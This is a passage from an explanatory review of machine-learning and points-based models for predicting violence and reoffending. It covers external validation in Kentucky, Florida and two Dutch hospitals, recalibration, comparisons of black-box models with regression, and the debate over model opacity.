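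Record-keeping may differ too. One prison may note a drinking problem whenever an officer sees signs of it, while another notes it only after a doctor's diagnosis. Daniel would have a 1 in the first prison and a 0 in the second, so his forecast would drop although nothing about him had changed. Outcomes may also be recorded differently, for example if the model learned from convictions but the new region has only arrests to test it against.

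The base rate may also change, as in the earlier example of a country with twice as much violent reoffending. The forecasts will then be too low or too high on average, but this alone does not reduce the AUC.

### Kentucky and Florida

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, studied people facing criminal charges in two places: 250,778 in the state of Kentucky and 1,954 in Broward County, Florida. They trained models in each place, using only predictors available in both, and tested every model at home and in the other place. These are the AUCs for XGBoost when it predicted new violent offences:

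| Trained in | Tested in | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Kentucky | 0.846 | 0.783 |
| Kentucky | Broward | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| Broward | Broward | 0.689 | 0.677 |
| Broward | Kentucky | 0.773 | 0.724 |

The Oxford review gives external AUCs of 0.69 and 0.68 for the Kentucky models, but those figures match the third row, where the model was both trained and tested on Broward data. Unless the 2023 journal version, which the review cites, changed the results, the correct external AUCs are 0.626 at six months and 0.652 at two years. On those figures, the AUC falls by 0.22 at six months and 0.13 at two years, instead of the 0.16 and 0.10 in the review.

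Most of the Kentucky model's 0.22 fall in AUC reflects how hard violence is to predict in Broward. A model trained in Broward reached only 0.689 there at six months, so 0.063 of the fall came from using a model trained elsewhere. The other 0.157 is the gap between the Kentucky model's AUC in Kentucky and the Broward model's AUC in Broward. Part of that gap could be due to the amount of training data, since each Broward model learned from only about 1,560 people, about 330 of whom had a new violent charge within two years. But the Public Safety Assessment, a published points score that American courts use before trial, shows a similar gap, and nobody retrained it for this study. Its AUC for violence within six months was 0.794 in Kentucky and 0.675 in Broward.

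At two years, the Kentucky model's AUC in Broward was only 0.025 lower than the local model's. This difference could be chance, because the local model's AUC varied by more than that between test slices (its standard deviation was 0.050). The loss is clearer in the other direction. The Broward model had a higher AUC in Kentucky than in Broward, but it was still 0.073 below Kentucky's own model at six months and 0.059 below it at two years. A model's AUC can therefore rise in an external test even though a locally trained model would do better. Comparing an outside model with a local one is more informative than comparing it with its own AUC in the place where it was trained, but few studies have the data to do this.

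Wang and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions should train models on their own data and update them. They discuss several reasons why Kentucky and Broward differ. For Kentucky, they counted only charges that led to a conviction, both as predictors and as outcomes. For Broward, they counted all charges, because limiting the data to convictions would have left only 1,297 people. The Kentucky file also covers only offences within the state, so someone who commits an assault in Tennessee counts as non-violent.

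These choices affected the two short points-based scores the team built to predict violence within two years, one for each place. Each item is worth one point, and a formula turns the total into a probability.

| | Kentucky | Broward |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 27 or younger | 30 or younger |
| Previous arrests | 2 or more | 7 or more |
| Previous violent charges | 1 or more | 4 or more |
| Other items | Male; an earlier prison or jail sentence | Current charge is violent; any charge in the last three years |
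| Probability | 1/(1 + e^(6 − score)) | 1/(1 + e^(4 − score)) |

For example, a 25-year-old man charged with theft has two previous arrests and one violent charge, all leading to convictions more than three years ago, and has never had a custodial sentence. He gets four points in Kentucky, a 12% risk, but only one point in Broward, a 5% risk. His risk is lower in Broward even though new violent charges are far more common there than new violent convictions are in Kentucky. Where the files include every charge, one violent charge is a weak predictor, and the Broward score adds a point only at the fourth violent charge.

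Wang and colleagues offer age as a partial explanation. The risk of any reoffending was highest between ages 18 and 29 in Broward and in the early to mid-30s in Kentucky. This difference explains less about violence, because both scores add a point for being young.

Base rates differed the most. Within two years, 21.0% of the Broward group had a new violent charge, while 3.4% of the Kentucky group had a new violent conviction. At six months, the figures were 8.4% and 0.7%. Some of that gap must come from counting charges in Broward and convictions in Kentucky, but the study cannot show how much.

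### Two Dutch hospitals

Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner test in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*. They used notes that psychiatrists and nurses wrote from four weeks before a patient's admission to 24 hours after it. An algorithm turned the notes into numbers, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary used them to predict whether the patient would threaten or attack someone during the rest of the first four weeks after admission.

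Menger and colleagues studied 3,189 admissions to the psychiatry department of the university hospital in Utrecht and 3,253 to a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area. After developing a model in Utrecht, they repeated the whole procedure in Rotterdam, training a new model on Rotterdam notes. They call this external validation, but it tests the procedure and not the Utrecht model. They then tested each hospital's model on data from the other.

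| Tested in | Trained in | AUC | Violent admissions flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.797 | 97 of 290 (33%) | 34% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.722 | 72 of 290 (25%) | 25% |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.764 | 83 of 247 (34%) | 34% |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.643 | 33 of 247 (13%) | 13% |

The training method worked well at both sites, but the models it produced performed worse when moved from one site to the other. In Rotterdam, the Utrecht model flagged slightly more admissions than the local model (246 against 242) but found fewer than half as many of the violent ones. Specificity stayed between 92.5% and 94.7% in all four tests, so reporting only specificity would have hidden the problem.

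The base rate cannot explain the losses, because it was similar in both hospitals, with violence in 9.1% of admissions in Utrecht and about 7.6% in Rotterdam. Both hospitals required staff to report every violent incident and rate its severity on the same scale. But the patients were very different. In Utrecht their average age was 34 and 48% were men, while in Rotterdam their average age was 46 and 64% were men. Mood disorders accounted for 18% of admissions in Utrecht but only 0.3% in Rotterdam, where diagnoses related to alcohol or drugs were almost four times as common.

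The wording of the notes also differed between the sites. In a separate analysis of single words, "aggressive" and "walked" were among the strongest signs of violence at both, but Utrecht staff wrote "colleague" and "door" where Rotterdam staff wrote "staff" and "office". "Dejected" was a sign of low risk in Utrecht, which had many depressed patients, but was not among the top 20 words in Rotterdam. A model that had learned to link low mood with low risk would have gained little from that link in Rotterdam. This may be why the Utrecht model's performance fell more than the Rotterdam model's, though the study did not test this.

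The Oxford review includes a 2018 paper by the same lead author but omits this one without explanation. The reviewers may have thought both papers covered the same patients, although the later paper adds a second hospital. Including the later paper would raise the number of externally validated studies to four out of 39.

Earlier reviews do not report the study's main result reliably. Parmigiani and colleagues give only one AUC, 0.76, from a test within one hospital. Watts and colleagues report both cross-site AUCs but switch sensitivity and specificity, so the Rotterdam model appears to catch 92.5% of violent admissions in Utrecht when it actually caught 24.8%. Going by the validation methods in Watts and colleagues' table, this was the only one of their 20 studies to test a model at another site.

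### The same army, a few years later

Anthony Rosellini and his colleagues built the army model, which they describe in *Predicting non-familial major physical violent crime perpetration in the US Army* (2015). They had administrative records on all 975,057 soldiers who served between 2004 and 2009. Of these, 5,771 committed a first major violent crime, such as murder, manslaughter or kidnapping, against someone outside the family. The Oxford review gives an AUC of 0.81 for this period and 0.77 for a group of soldiers from 2011 to 2013.

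The small loss is unsurprising in a temporal test, because the later soldiers had the same employer and largely the same kinds of records, and some had probably served in the earlier period too. The result is good evidence that the army could have kept using the model for a few years. It provides little evidence about how the model would perform in another army, and none about how it would perform on people leaving prison.

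Press reports on the study give another measure, the percentage of all crimes that were committed by the 5% of soldiers with the highest scores. HealthDay's *Research may help spot soldiers at risk for workplace violence* gives 36% for men in the original data, and Harvard Medical School's *Predicting Violent Crime* gives 50.5% for the later group. The model seems to have improved on this measure, although its AUC fell.

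If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 puts about 34% of the crimes in the top 5%, close to the reported 36%. An AUC of 0.77 would put only 27% there, so the reported 50.5% is surprising. The model may have picked out the most dangerous soldiers well and ranked everyone else less well. The two results may also not be comparable, because the first is for men only, and ranking men and women together moves more of the crimes into the top group, since few women commit them. If the later group included only a small number of crimes, chance could also have raised the figure.

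Even in the high-risk group, almost all soldiers committed no such crime. The top 5% in the original data is about 48,750 soldiers. If they included 36% of the 5,771 offenders, or about 2,080 people, then 4.3% of the flagged soldiers were offenders. At the same base rate, including 50.5% of offenders would raise this to 6%.

### A doubtful test of a school violence model

The third externally validated model in the Oxford review, from Drew Barzman's team at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, is a support vector machine that analyses text. It had an AUC of 0.98 in its own data and 0.91 in a geographic test. The review's source for this model is a 2022 paper whose title is about the predictive validity of the BRACHA, a short questionnaire for rating the risk of aggression in young psychiatric patients. The paper may contain a machine learning analysis not mentioned in its title, but the figures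 also look like those of an earlier project by the same team.

Neuroscience News' *Pilot Study Validates Artificial Intelligence to Help Predict School Violence* describes that project. The team interviewed 103 teenagers from 74 schools. It had recruited them in psychiatric clinics, wards and emergency departments after a change in behaviour or an act of aggression. An algorithm then used the interview transcripts to sort the students by risk. Its AUC was 0.91, the same as the review's external result. The review lists 54 cases, which would be 52% of the 103 students and fits the report that the risk groups were about equal in size. If the 0.91 comes from this pilot, it is not the result of a test at a second site.

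The algorithm's target was the team's own rating of each student's risk, and Barzman said of the pilot, "We did not gather outcome data". An AUC of 0.91 would therefore mean that the algorithm usually agreed with the clinicians, not that it predicted violence. NIH's funding record, *Automated Risk Assessment for School Violence Prevention*, lists validation at multiple sites as an aim of a project that began in 2021. Before relying on the 0.91, a reader should find it in the 2022 paper and check that the test students came from somewhere else and that the outcome was actual violence.

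### Repairing the probabilities

A service that imports a model can often correct its probabilities without rebuilding it. This is called recalibration. The researcher collects the model's forecasts for local people, waits for the outcomes and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept, *a*, moves all the forecasts up or down, and the slope, *b*, spreads them out or pulls them together. A slope below 1 corrects an overfitted model's forecasts by making the extreme ones milder.

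The invented calibration example in the section on accuracy figures had forecasts that were too low for the safest group and too high for the riskiest. Setting *a* to −0.48 and *b* to 0.58 corrects most of this:

| Original forecast | Observed rate | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 17% | 18% | 20% |
| 27% | 25% | 26% |
| 42% | 34% | 34% |

Daniel's forecast would go from 31% to 28%. The order of the forecasts does not change, so neither does the AUC.

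Applying this repair to the Kentucky model would mean adding about 2.02 to everyone's log-odds, to raise the average forecast from 3.4% to Broward's 21%. The probabilities would then be roughly right on average, but the two-year AUC would still be 0.652. The forecast would also become the chance of a violent charge instead of a violent conviction.

Better ranking requires new weights, and often new predictors, which means training on local data. Retraining raised the AUC in Rotterdam from 0.643 to 0.764, but it took thousands of admissions. Recalibration needs far fewer violent cases because it estimates only two numbers.

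The Genetic Risk and Outcome of Psychosis (GROUP) Investigators (2022), in *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour*, tested a transparent tool in a new place. OxMIV (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence) estimates the risk of violence in people with severe mental illness. The researchers applied it to 637 Dutch patients with schizophrenia and related disorders, with an average age of 27, and used several sources of information to identify the 59 (9%) who were violent over three years. The AUC was 0.67 (interval 0.61 to 0.73), only slightly better than the 0.626 to 0.652 that the Kentucky and Utrecht models achieved outside their original settings. OxMIV's accuracy was modest even though the tool is transparent, but its transparency makes the recalibration easier to check because readers can see the formula before and after.

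The calibration results are harder to interpret. The ratio of predicted to observed violence was 1.2, which would mean about 71 predicted cases against 59 real ones, but the researchers also write that the original tool systematically underestimated individual risks. Both can be true if the tool greatly overestimated the risk for a few patients and slightly underestimated it for most of the others. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.09. Giving every patient the same 9.3% risk would have scored 0.084, so the tool's forecasts were no more accurate overall than that.

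Recalibrating the intercept and slope corrected the underestimation, and the GROUP Investigators consider the new version usable alongside clinical judgement in Dutch services. Overfitting is unlikely because only two numbers were estimated from 59 cases. However, the model's ability to rank patients by risk is still limited, and the true rate of violence in such patients is uncertain, with an interval of about 7% to 11.5%.

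### Testing before use, and again later

Calling a model "validated" means little without naming the place and period in which it was tested. The Utrecht model would pass a test in Utrecht but fail one in Rotterdam, 60 kilometres away. The COVR, the commercial tool from the MacArthur study, also did much better in some later studies than in others. The population of a single place can also change over time. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that the average age of people arrested in New York State rose by two years between 1990 and 2010, and that offending by young people has fallen since the 1990s. A model that treats youth as a strong risk factor will slowly become miscalibrated there.

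Services can also change what they use a tool for. COMPAS appears to have been designed for people on parole, but Broward County used it for defendants awaiting trial. Kozhevnikova and colleagues recommend testing even high-quality models in the setting where a service plans to use them. None of the black-box models they list has had a series of independent outside tests, which also makes it harder to combine results.

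A local test should start from a fixed model and a fixed cut-off, and it should cover the people staff will make decisions about. Predictors should come from the records as they stood on the day of the decision, including gaps and errors, because tidying the files afterwards will make the model look better than it will be in use. The service can often run this test on old records, without waiting years for new outcomes.

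The test also needs enough violent cases. Suppose a model has a measured AUC of 0.75 in a hospital where 5% of patients become violent. With 400 patients, 20 of them violent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.88, which covers both a poor model and a very good one. With 2,000 patients, 100 of them violent, it narrows to about 0.69 to 0.81. The 11 Rotterdam wards recorded 247 violent admissions in about 27 months. At that rate, 100 would take about 11 months. A single ward might need ten years, so it would do better to pool its records with those of similar wards.

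Staff should not act on the scores while a model is being tested on new patients, because preventing violence makes the model look less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 released prisoners, the model flagged 362 people, 146 of whom became violent. If extra supervision had prevented half of that violence, only 73 would have become violent. The positive predictive value would have fallen from 40% to 20% and the sensitivity from 73% to 57%, even though the model was the same and its scores had helped prevent violence. The same problem makes it difficult to check a model already in use. One option is to compare services that act on the scores with similar ones that do not.

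Researchers are still publishing new models tested at only one site. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came out in September, the month of the Oxford review's last search. The team studied 346 patients with schizophrenia in one hospital in Liaoning, China, of whom 123 had been violent. One model used 18 facts from the patient's history, another used 39 behaviours that nurses rated every week, and the final score was a weighted combination of the two. Of the six algorithms the team tried, regularised logistic regression performed best, so the final model is not a black box.

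The blended model had an AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.795 for the history alone and 0.800 for the nurses' ratings alone. The reported sensitivity and specificity correspond to correctly classifying 29 of 37 violent patients and 56 of 67 others, which makes a test group of 104, chosen at random from the same hospital. With so few patients, the confidence interval for the AUC is roughly 0.80 to 0.95. The team reports that a blending weight of 0.37 worked best. If it chose that weight using the test patients, the AUC of 0.874 is slightly too high.

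A second hospital could test this model on its existing files only if its nurses already filled in the same 39 items every Friday. It would also have to define the outcome the same way, counting smashed windows but not verbal threats. The Dutch hospitals counted threats but not vandalism. Meng and colleagues excluded patients whose first violent act came in the first week after admission, so the model has never been tested on them, and a second hospital would have to exclude them too.

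## Comparing black-box models with simpler ones

A black-box model is harder to check and explain than a points score, so a service has little reason to choose one unless it predicts better. Reviewers disagree about whether it does. Parmigiani and colleagues report that machine learning tends to outperform structured risk assessment instruments. Kozhevnikova and colleagues argue that black boxes usually don't predict better than classical statistics on routine records with a moderate number of predictors, and they recommend using them only for large, complex datasets.

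The evidence for the trend is weak. Three of Parmigiani's eight studies had an AUC above 0.80, whereas an older review had found medians of 0.70 to 0.74 for the instruments. The highest of the three, 0.95, came from a study of 75 patients. Its model used brain scans and the patient's total score on the HCR-20, so one of its predictors was already an instrument's result. The other two, 0.83 from Zurich and 0.88 from Ontario, come from the sorting studies described earlier, not from forecasts. The 0.88 was also obtained with elastic net, which is a form of logistic regression.

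### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two models needs the same people, the same outcome and the same test data, because AUC changes with all three. For example, the Public Safety Assessment had an AUC about 0.12 higher in Kentucky than in Florida, although it was the same tool in both states. Few algorithms in this field differ by that much when tested on the same data.

A shared test set also makes small differences in accuracy easier to judge. McNemar's test uses only the people whom one model classifies correctly and the other gets wrong, because only those cases affect which model is more accurate. If one model alone is right about 12 people and the other alone is right about 8, the difference could easily be chance.

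A fair comparison also requires fitting the simpler model carefully. Researchers sometimes compare a well-tuned random forest with a plain logistic regression that has no protection against overfitting. In *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* (2026), a study of older adults, a random forest beat plain regression by 0.047 in AUC. Its lead over lasso regression, which limits overfitting, was 0.031 and only just statistically significant. It beat a seven-variable points score by 0.024, a difference that could be due to chance.

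### Head-to-head results for violence

The largest hospital comparison is the Texan study by Suchting and colleagues (2018), which used 29,841 records and 328 predictors to predict aggressive events. Watts and colleagues list the AUCs of its four methods:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Penalised regression | 0.780 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.777 |
| Random forest | 0.742 |
| Deep neural network | 0.714 |

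Only 1.4% of the records had an aggressive event, about 420 in total, so the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.780 is roughly 0.75 to 0.81. The first two methods are therefore indistinguishable, and the neural network was probably worse. But the flexible methods had only 1.3 events per predictor to learn from, and they might have done better with ten times as many.

In the Canadian study of 275 patients with schizophrenia (K. Z. Wang and others, 2020), the seven methods had almost the same AUC, and McNemar's test showed no significant difference between any two of them. Parmigiani and colleagues nevertheless describe the random forest as marginally better than the rest. The forest had the highest accuracy, 62%, but predicting no violence for everyone would have been right 63% of the time, because 172 of the 275 patients were non-violent. Parsaei and colleagues report that the forest identified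 32% of the violent patients, while logistic regression identified 54% but gave more false alarms.

Etzler, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning and Risk Assessment*, followed 511 Austrian men convicted of sexual offences for an average of 8.2 years. They gave a random forest and a logistic regression the same predictors, taken from two established instruments, the Static-99 and the Stable-2007. The forest predicted no better than the regression, and a search inside it found no robust non-linear effects. The Oxford table lists 46 men with the outcome, which puts the 95% interval for the forest's AUC of 0.78 at about 0.70 to 0.86, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for either method. The instruments' designers had also chosen items that work when added up, which favours regression.

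Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017) tested whether a score short enough to work out by hand could compete with black-box models. They used records of about 33,800 prisoners released in 15 American states in 1994. Their method, the supersparse linear integer model, searches for a small set of predictors with whole-number points that classifies people as accurately as possible. This is harder to compute than regression because whole-number points cannot be adjusted gradually, but the resulting score fits on a card. Boosting, support vector machines and ridge regression (another form of penalised regression) performed about equally well, and the short scores matched them on many of the outcomes.

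Comparisons with risk assessment instruments give similar results, at least for reoffending in general. *The Application of Machine Learning to a General Risk–Need Assessment Instrument* (Ghasemi, Anvari and colleagues, 2020) used nearly 100,000 assessments from Ontario with the LS/CMI, which adds up 43 yes-or-no items. Decision trees, random forests and support vector machines had about the same overall AUC as the simple total, but they were better at ranking people with identical totals. The total cannot rank two people who both score 20, so its AUC within that group is 0.50 by definition. The algorithms used the individual items and reached nearly 0.60.

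Duwe and Kim's work in Minnesota, which Ghasemi and colleagues summarise, is more favourable to machine learning. In 2016 they found that learned models predicted better than simple point-adding among 40,000 released prisoners. A year later they compared 12 algorithms on 27,772 people. The newer methods were modestly better at predicting general reoffending (0.781 for random forests), but the best method varied across ten combinations of sex and outcome.

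### Evidence from other fields

Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies of clinical prediction with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. They measured differences on the logit scale, log(AUC/(1 − AUC)). In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.18. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, a lead of 0.34 would give machine learning an AUC of 0.81, while the interval from the low-risk comparisons would give it one between 0.71 and 0.78. Machine learning therefore appeared to do better mainly in the comparisons that were more open to bias, though a gain or loss of about 0.03 in AUC is still possible.

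Later work qualifies this without overturning it. *Don't dismiss logistic regression* (2020) compared random forests with plain logistic regressions on 556 public datasets. The forests scored 0.061 higher on average, and 0.077 higher on the 277 smaller datasets. But the datasets cover many kinds of problem, including artificial ones with sharp rules, and the regressions were not carefully built. The researchers then used the forests to find interactions, meaning predictors whose effect depends on another predictor, and added them to the regressions. This is a sensible use of a black box because the final model stays readable.

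*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025), a review of stroke models, found a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning (range 0.65 to 0.98), but the figures for the two types of model came from different patients. For reoffending, the review table in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) lists seven studies that tried the family of models that includes logistic regression, and a model from that family performed best in five of them.

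Regression does not always produce better-calibrated probabilities, although Kozhevnikova and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer it. Tollenaar and van der Heijden again used Dutch records in *Optimizing predictive performance of criminal recidivism models using registration data* (2019). For general reoffending, the models ranked people almost identically, but random forests and penalised regression were both badly calibrated.

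### Why regression keeps up

Black-box models can find interactions that a plain regression misses, but an interaction may not change how people rank by risk of violence. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 released prisoners, drinking doubles the risk for people with a previous assault and makes no difference for the others. Each combination of drinking and previous assault has 250 people.

| Group | True rate | Regression's forecast |
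|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 7% |
| Drinking only | 10% | 13% |
| Previous assault only | 20% | 23% |
| Both | 40% | 37% |

The regression has no term for the interaction, so it spreads the effect of drinking over everyone, and its probabilities are off by three percentage points in each group. Yet its AUC is 0.695, the same as a forest that has learned the true rates. The regression wrongly ranks the second group above the first, but because both groups are equally violent, this ranks the violent person higher in as many pairs as it ranks them lower. A black box gains AUC only if the interaction changes the order of groups with different risks, for instance if drinking raised the risk for some people and lowered it for others. Most known risk factors for violence seem to change the risk in only one direction. Errors in the outcome data and small samples also make subtle patterns harder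 to detect.

### What a list of black-box models leaves out

The Oxford table does not show how regression performed on the same data, but for nine of the listed studies other sources supply the comparison:

| Study | Black box on the Oxford list (AUC) | Simpler models in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Grann and Långström, Sweden | Neural network, 0.72 | Logistic regression, 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Liu and colleagues, UK | Neural network, 0.71 | Regression and a decision tree only marginally worse |
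| Tollenaar and van der Heijden | Support vector machine, 0.73 | Logistic regression, 0.74 |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Neural network, 0.73 | Logistic regression comparable |
| Zeng, Ustun and Rudin | Boosting, 0.72 | Ridge regression about equal |
| K. Z. Wang and others, Canada | Random forest, 0.63 | Logistic regression, 0.64 |
| Etzler and colleagues | Random forest, 0.78 | Logistic regression as good |
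| Sonnweber and colleagues, Zurich | Boosting, 0.76 | Naive Bayes 0.76 and regression 0.68, in training data |
| Chinese hospital study | Random forest, 0.96 | Lasso, 0.90 |

In the first seven studies, the black-box model had no meaningful lead. In the Zurich study, it clearly outperformed regression but did little or no better than naive Bayes, which is also interpretable. The forest's lead in the Chinese hospital may depend on how staff filled in a questionnaire. Most of the studies in which regression performed about as well are therefore still on the list, but under the name of the black-box model. If the reviewers had included the Texan study, they would have listed boosting at 0.777 instead of regression at 0.780, because their rule was to list the best black-box model.

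Kozhevnikova and colleagues still reach a cautious conclusion, but Etzler's is the only study from their own list that they cite for it, though several others would also have supported it. Their introduction states that black-box methods often perform better than traditional ones, but one of the two sources they cite for this is, judging by its title, a study of phishing detection.

### Clinical notes

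Complex models are easier to justify for text, because the predictors are not already defined. A regression on word counts gives "threatened to hit a nurse" and "denies that he threatened to hit a nurse" nearly the same score, whereas a network that processes words in context can tell them apart. Dobbins and colleagues (2024) used BERT, which learned general patterns of language from a huge body of text before it was trained on hospital notes. It therefore needs fewer local examples than a network trained from scratch.

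Dobbins and colleagues predicted violence and threats against healthcare staff, with 246 cases and an AUC of 0.78. That is close to the median for the whole Oxford list. Other text models did worse, with AUCs of 0.69 in Taiwan and 0.65 for Australian police and health records. The way researchers converted text into numbers helps to explain the range, and it mattered more than most choices of algorithm. In the 2018 Dutch study, as summarised by Watts and colleagues, the same type of recurrent network had an AUC of 0.654 when the researchers converted the notes word by word and 0.788 when they converted each document as a whole. BERT dates from 2018, and none of the 40 models uses the far larger language models that have since replaced it, so the published results probably understate how accurately models can predict violence from text.

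### Forecasts that change from day to day

Most models in this field give each person a single score, although risk changes over time. Kozhevnikova and colleagues cite evidence that the risk of reoffending falls the longer someone stays out of trouble, and that some events raise the risk of violence mainly in the following week. They recommend testing models that update their forecasts. Forecasts can be updated without a black-box model. In a method called landmarking, a researcher refits an ordinary survival regression at a series of dates, each time using what is known about the people still at risk.

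Neural networks built for sequences are the main alternative. *RNN-BOF* (2023) describes one that produces rolling forecasts of aggression, trained on data from 83 psychiatric patients. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes another, PRIME, built with a much larger dataset of 403,098 daily records of 4,651 patients. The records came from the Waypoint Centre in Ontario, a hospital with both forensic and ordinary psychiatric wards. PRIME processes up to seven days of a patient's records in order, carries information forward from each day to the next, and gives more weight to the days that seem most informative.

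PRIME predicts any adverse mental health event that staff log in the next 24 hours, including violence, self-harm and suicide attempts. This may be more useful to a ward than predicting violence alone, but the model's accuracy for violence is unknown.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested early versions on held-out patients and on data from 2023, then trained the final model on data from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on the first eight months of 2024. This is temporal validation at one hospital. The 2024 data included 2,106 events in 48,313 patient-days, a base rate of 4.4%. The paper gives the AUC as 0.83 in some places and 0.81 in others. The Brier score was 0.036, about 14% better than the 0.042 from forecasting 4.4% every day. At the chosen cut-off, the model caught 30% of events, but only 16% among Black and First Nations patients, though both groups were small. The paper does not report how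 many of the model's alarms were false.

The comparisons exaggerate PRIME's advantage. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared it with the DASA-IV, a seven-item checklist that nurses use to predict aggression in the short term. They reduced the DASA-IV to a yes-or-no flag, for which they report an AUC of 0.61, and used it to predict self-harm as well as aggression. The AUC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so if they had also reduced PRIME to a flag, at the cut-off that catches 30% of events, its AUC could not have exceeded (0.30 + 1)/2 = 0.65.

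The machine learning baselines have a similar problem. One of them, a boosting model, caught 2% of events and had an AUC of 0.51. The researchers apparently calculated the AUC from the model's yes-or-no flags instead of its probabilities. Calculated that way, the AUC is close to 0.5 for any model that flags almost no one, so it is a poor measure of how well this model ranked patients. The researchers did not test a regression or a simple count of each patient's recent incidents.

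A count of each patient's past incidents might have done well, because about 70% of the patients had no incident at all, while 22 had more than 83 each. Among patients with no incident in the training years, PRIME's AUC was only 0.62, so much of its accuracy seems to come from recognising people who have had incidents before. Other evidence also suggests that updating predictions adds little. When researchers assessed 89 psychiatric patients 624 times in all, a model with a score for changeable risk factors had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 without that score. *The development of early warning scores or alerting systems* (2024) covers nine psychiatric early-warning models, but they predict events as different as restraint and medical emergencies, so we can't tell from their AUCs which method is best.

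### The dispute over opacity

Even a black box that predicts slightly better may be a bad choice if nobody can see why it flagged someone. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and a co-author of the short scoring systems, argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. She first argues that, on structured data with meaningful predictors, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes once researchers put work into them. Her example is a three-line rule that predicts rearrest from age, sex and previous offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS in Florida.

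Her second point concerns explainable AI, methods that explain a black-box model after it has been built. For Daniel, such a method might start from the base rate of 20%, add seven points for the previous assault, four for drinking and three for his early first conviction, and subtract three for his age, which gives 31%. The explanation is a simplified copy of the model. If the copy matches the model for 90 people in 100, it describes the model wrongly for the other ten. If it always matched, the service could use the copy instead of the black box.

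McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Believing in black boxes*, reply that medicine has long relied on treatments whose mechanism nobody understood, and on clinicians who cannot fully explain their own judgement. They argue that evidence from good trials is what justifies a treatment, that explanations are worth having only if they improve performance or trust, and that researchers should focus on testing.

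Violence models do not meet the standard in that argument. A drug with an unknown mechanism has usually passed several trials, while external tests of violence models are rare, and none of the Oxford studies showed that using a model prevented any violence. The analogy is also weaker in criminal justice, where the person flagged may want to contest the decision. If a clerk enters Daniel's four convictions as 14, his lawyer can quickly find the error in a points score, but with a 400-input network she may not learn that the number of convictions affected the prediction. McCoy's position is easier to accept for a ward deciding which patient a nurse should see first.

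### Explanations and causes

Kozhevnikova and colleagues prefer simple models for routine data and recommend explainable AI where a black box is necessary, mainly because it may help practitioners trust the model. However, that trust is useful only if it is warranted, which an explanation cannot establish.

Dolatabadi and colleagues explained PRIME's forecasts with integrated gradients, a method that moves each input in small steps from a neutral value to the patient's real one and adds up the resulting changes in the forecast. By this measure, length of stay was the strongest clinical variable, and heterosexual orientation and male sex were the strongest demographic ones. A nurse cannot act on these results, although a hospital might reasonably ask why the model includes sexual orientation. Explanations are more useful to developers. Etzler's team, for example, used them to look for non-linear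 effects.

An explanation also describes the model, not the causes of violence. The four points for Daniel's drinking do not mean treatment would lower his risk by four points, because drinking may only be a sign of something else, such as the company he keeps. Causal machine learning tries to estimate the effect of treatment. Suppose Daniel and another man both have a 31% risk, and treatment for drinking would reduce Daniel's to 20% but leave the other man's unchanged. A prediction model would give them the same score, while a causal model would rank Daniel first for treatment.

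Nobody can observe the same man both with and without treatment, so a causal model has to compare groups. Ordinary records are a poor basis for this comparison. If probation officers send the most worrying drinkers to treatment, the treated men may reoffend more often, and a naive model would then estimate that treatment increases violence. Kozhevnikova and colleagues therefore call for experimental or quasi-experimental data, and say it is not yet known whether causal modelling will work for violence. Two of them have argued elsewhere that some decisions don't need a causal model, since an accurate forecast may be enough to decide who gets a full assessment.

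The amount of data needed is a further obstacle. A randomised trial that could reliably detect a fall in violence from 31% to 26% would need about 1,270 people in each arm, and it would establish only the average effect. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between the effects on two equal halves of the sample, such as younger and older men, would take about four times as many people, or roughly 10,000 in total.

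## Rating the quality of the studies

Three of the reviews graded their studies with the same checklist, PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool). Wolff, Moons and colleagues define "bias" in *PROBAST* as flaws in a study's design, conduct or analysis that systematically distort its reported accuracy, in either direction. A high risk-of-bias rating is a reason to distrust a figure but does not prove it wrong.

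### Twenty questions in four domains

| Domain | Questions |
|---|---|
| Participants (2) | Do the data come from a suitable source, such as a cohort? Did the researchers include and exclude the right people? |
| Predictors (3) | Did they define and measure predictors the same way for everyone? Did they do so without knowing the outcome? Will staff have every predictor when they use the model? |
| Outcome (6) | Did they determine the outcome by a suitable method? Is the definition standard or fixed in advance? Does it leave out the predictors? Did they apply it the same way to everyone? Did they determine it without knowing the predictors? Is the time between predictors and outcome suitable? |
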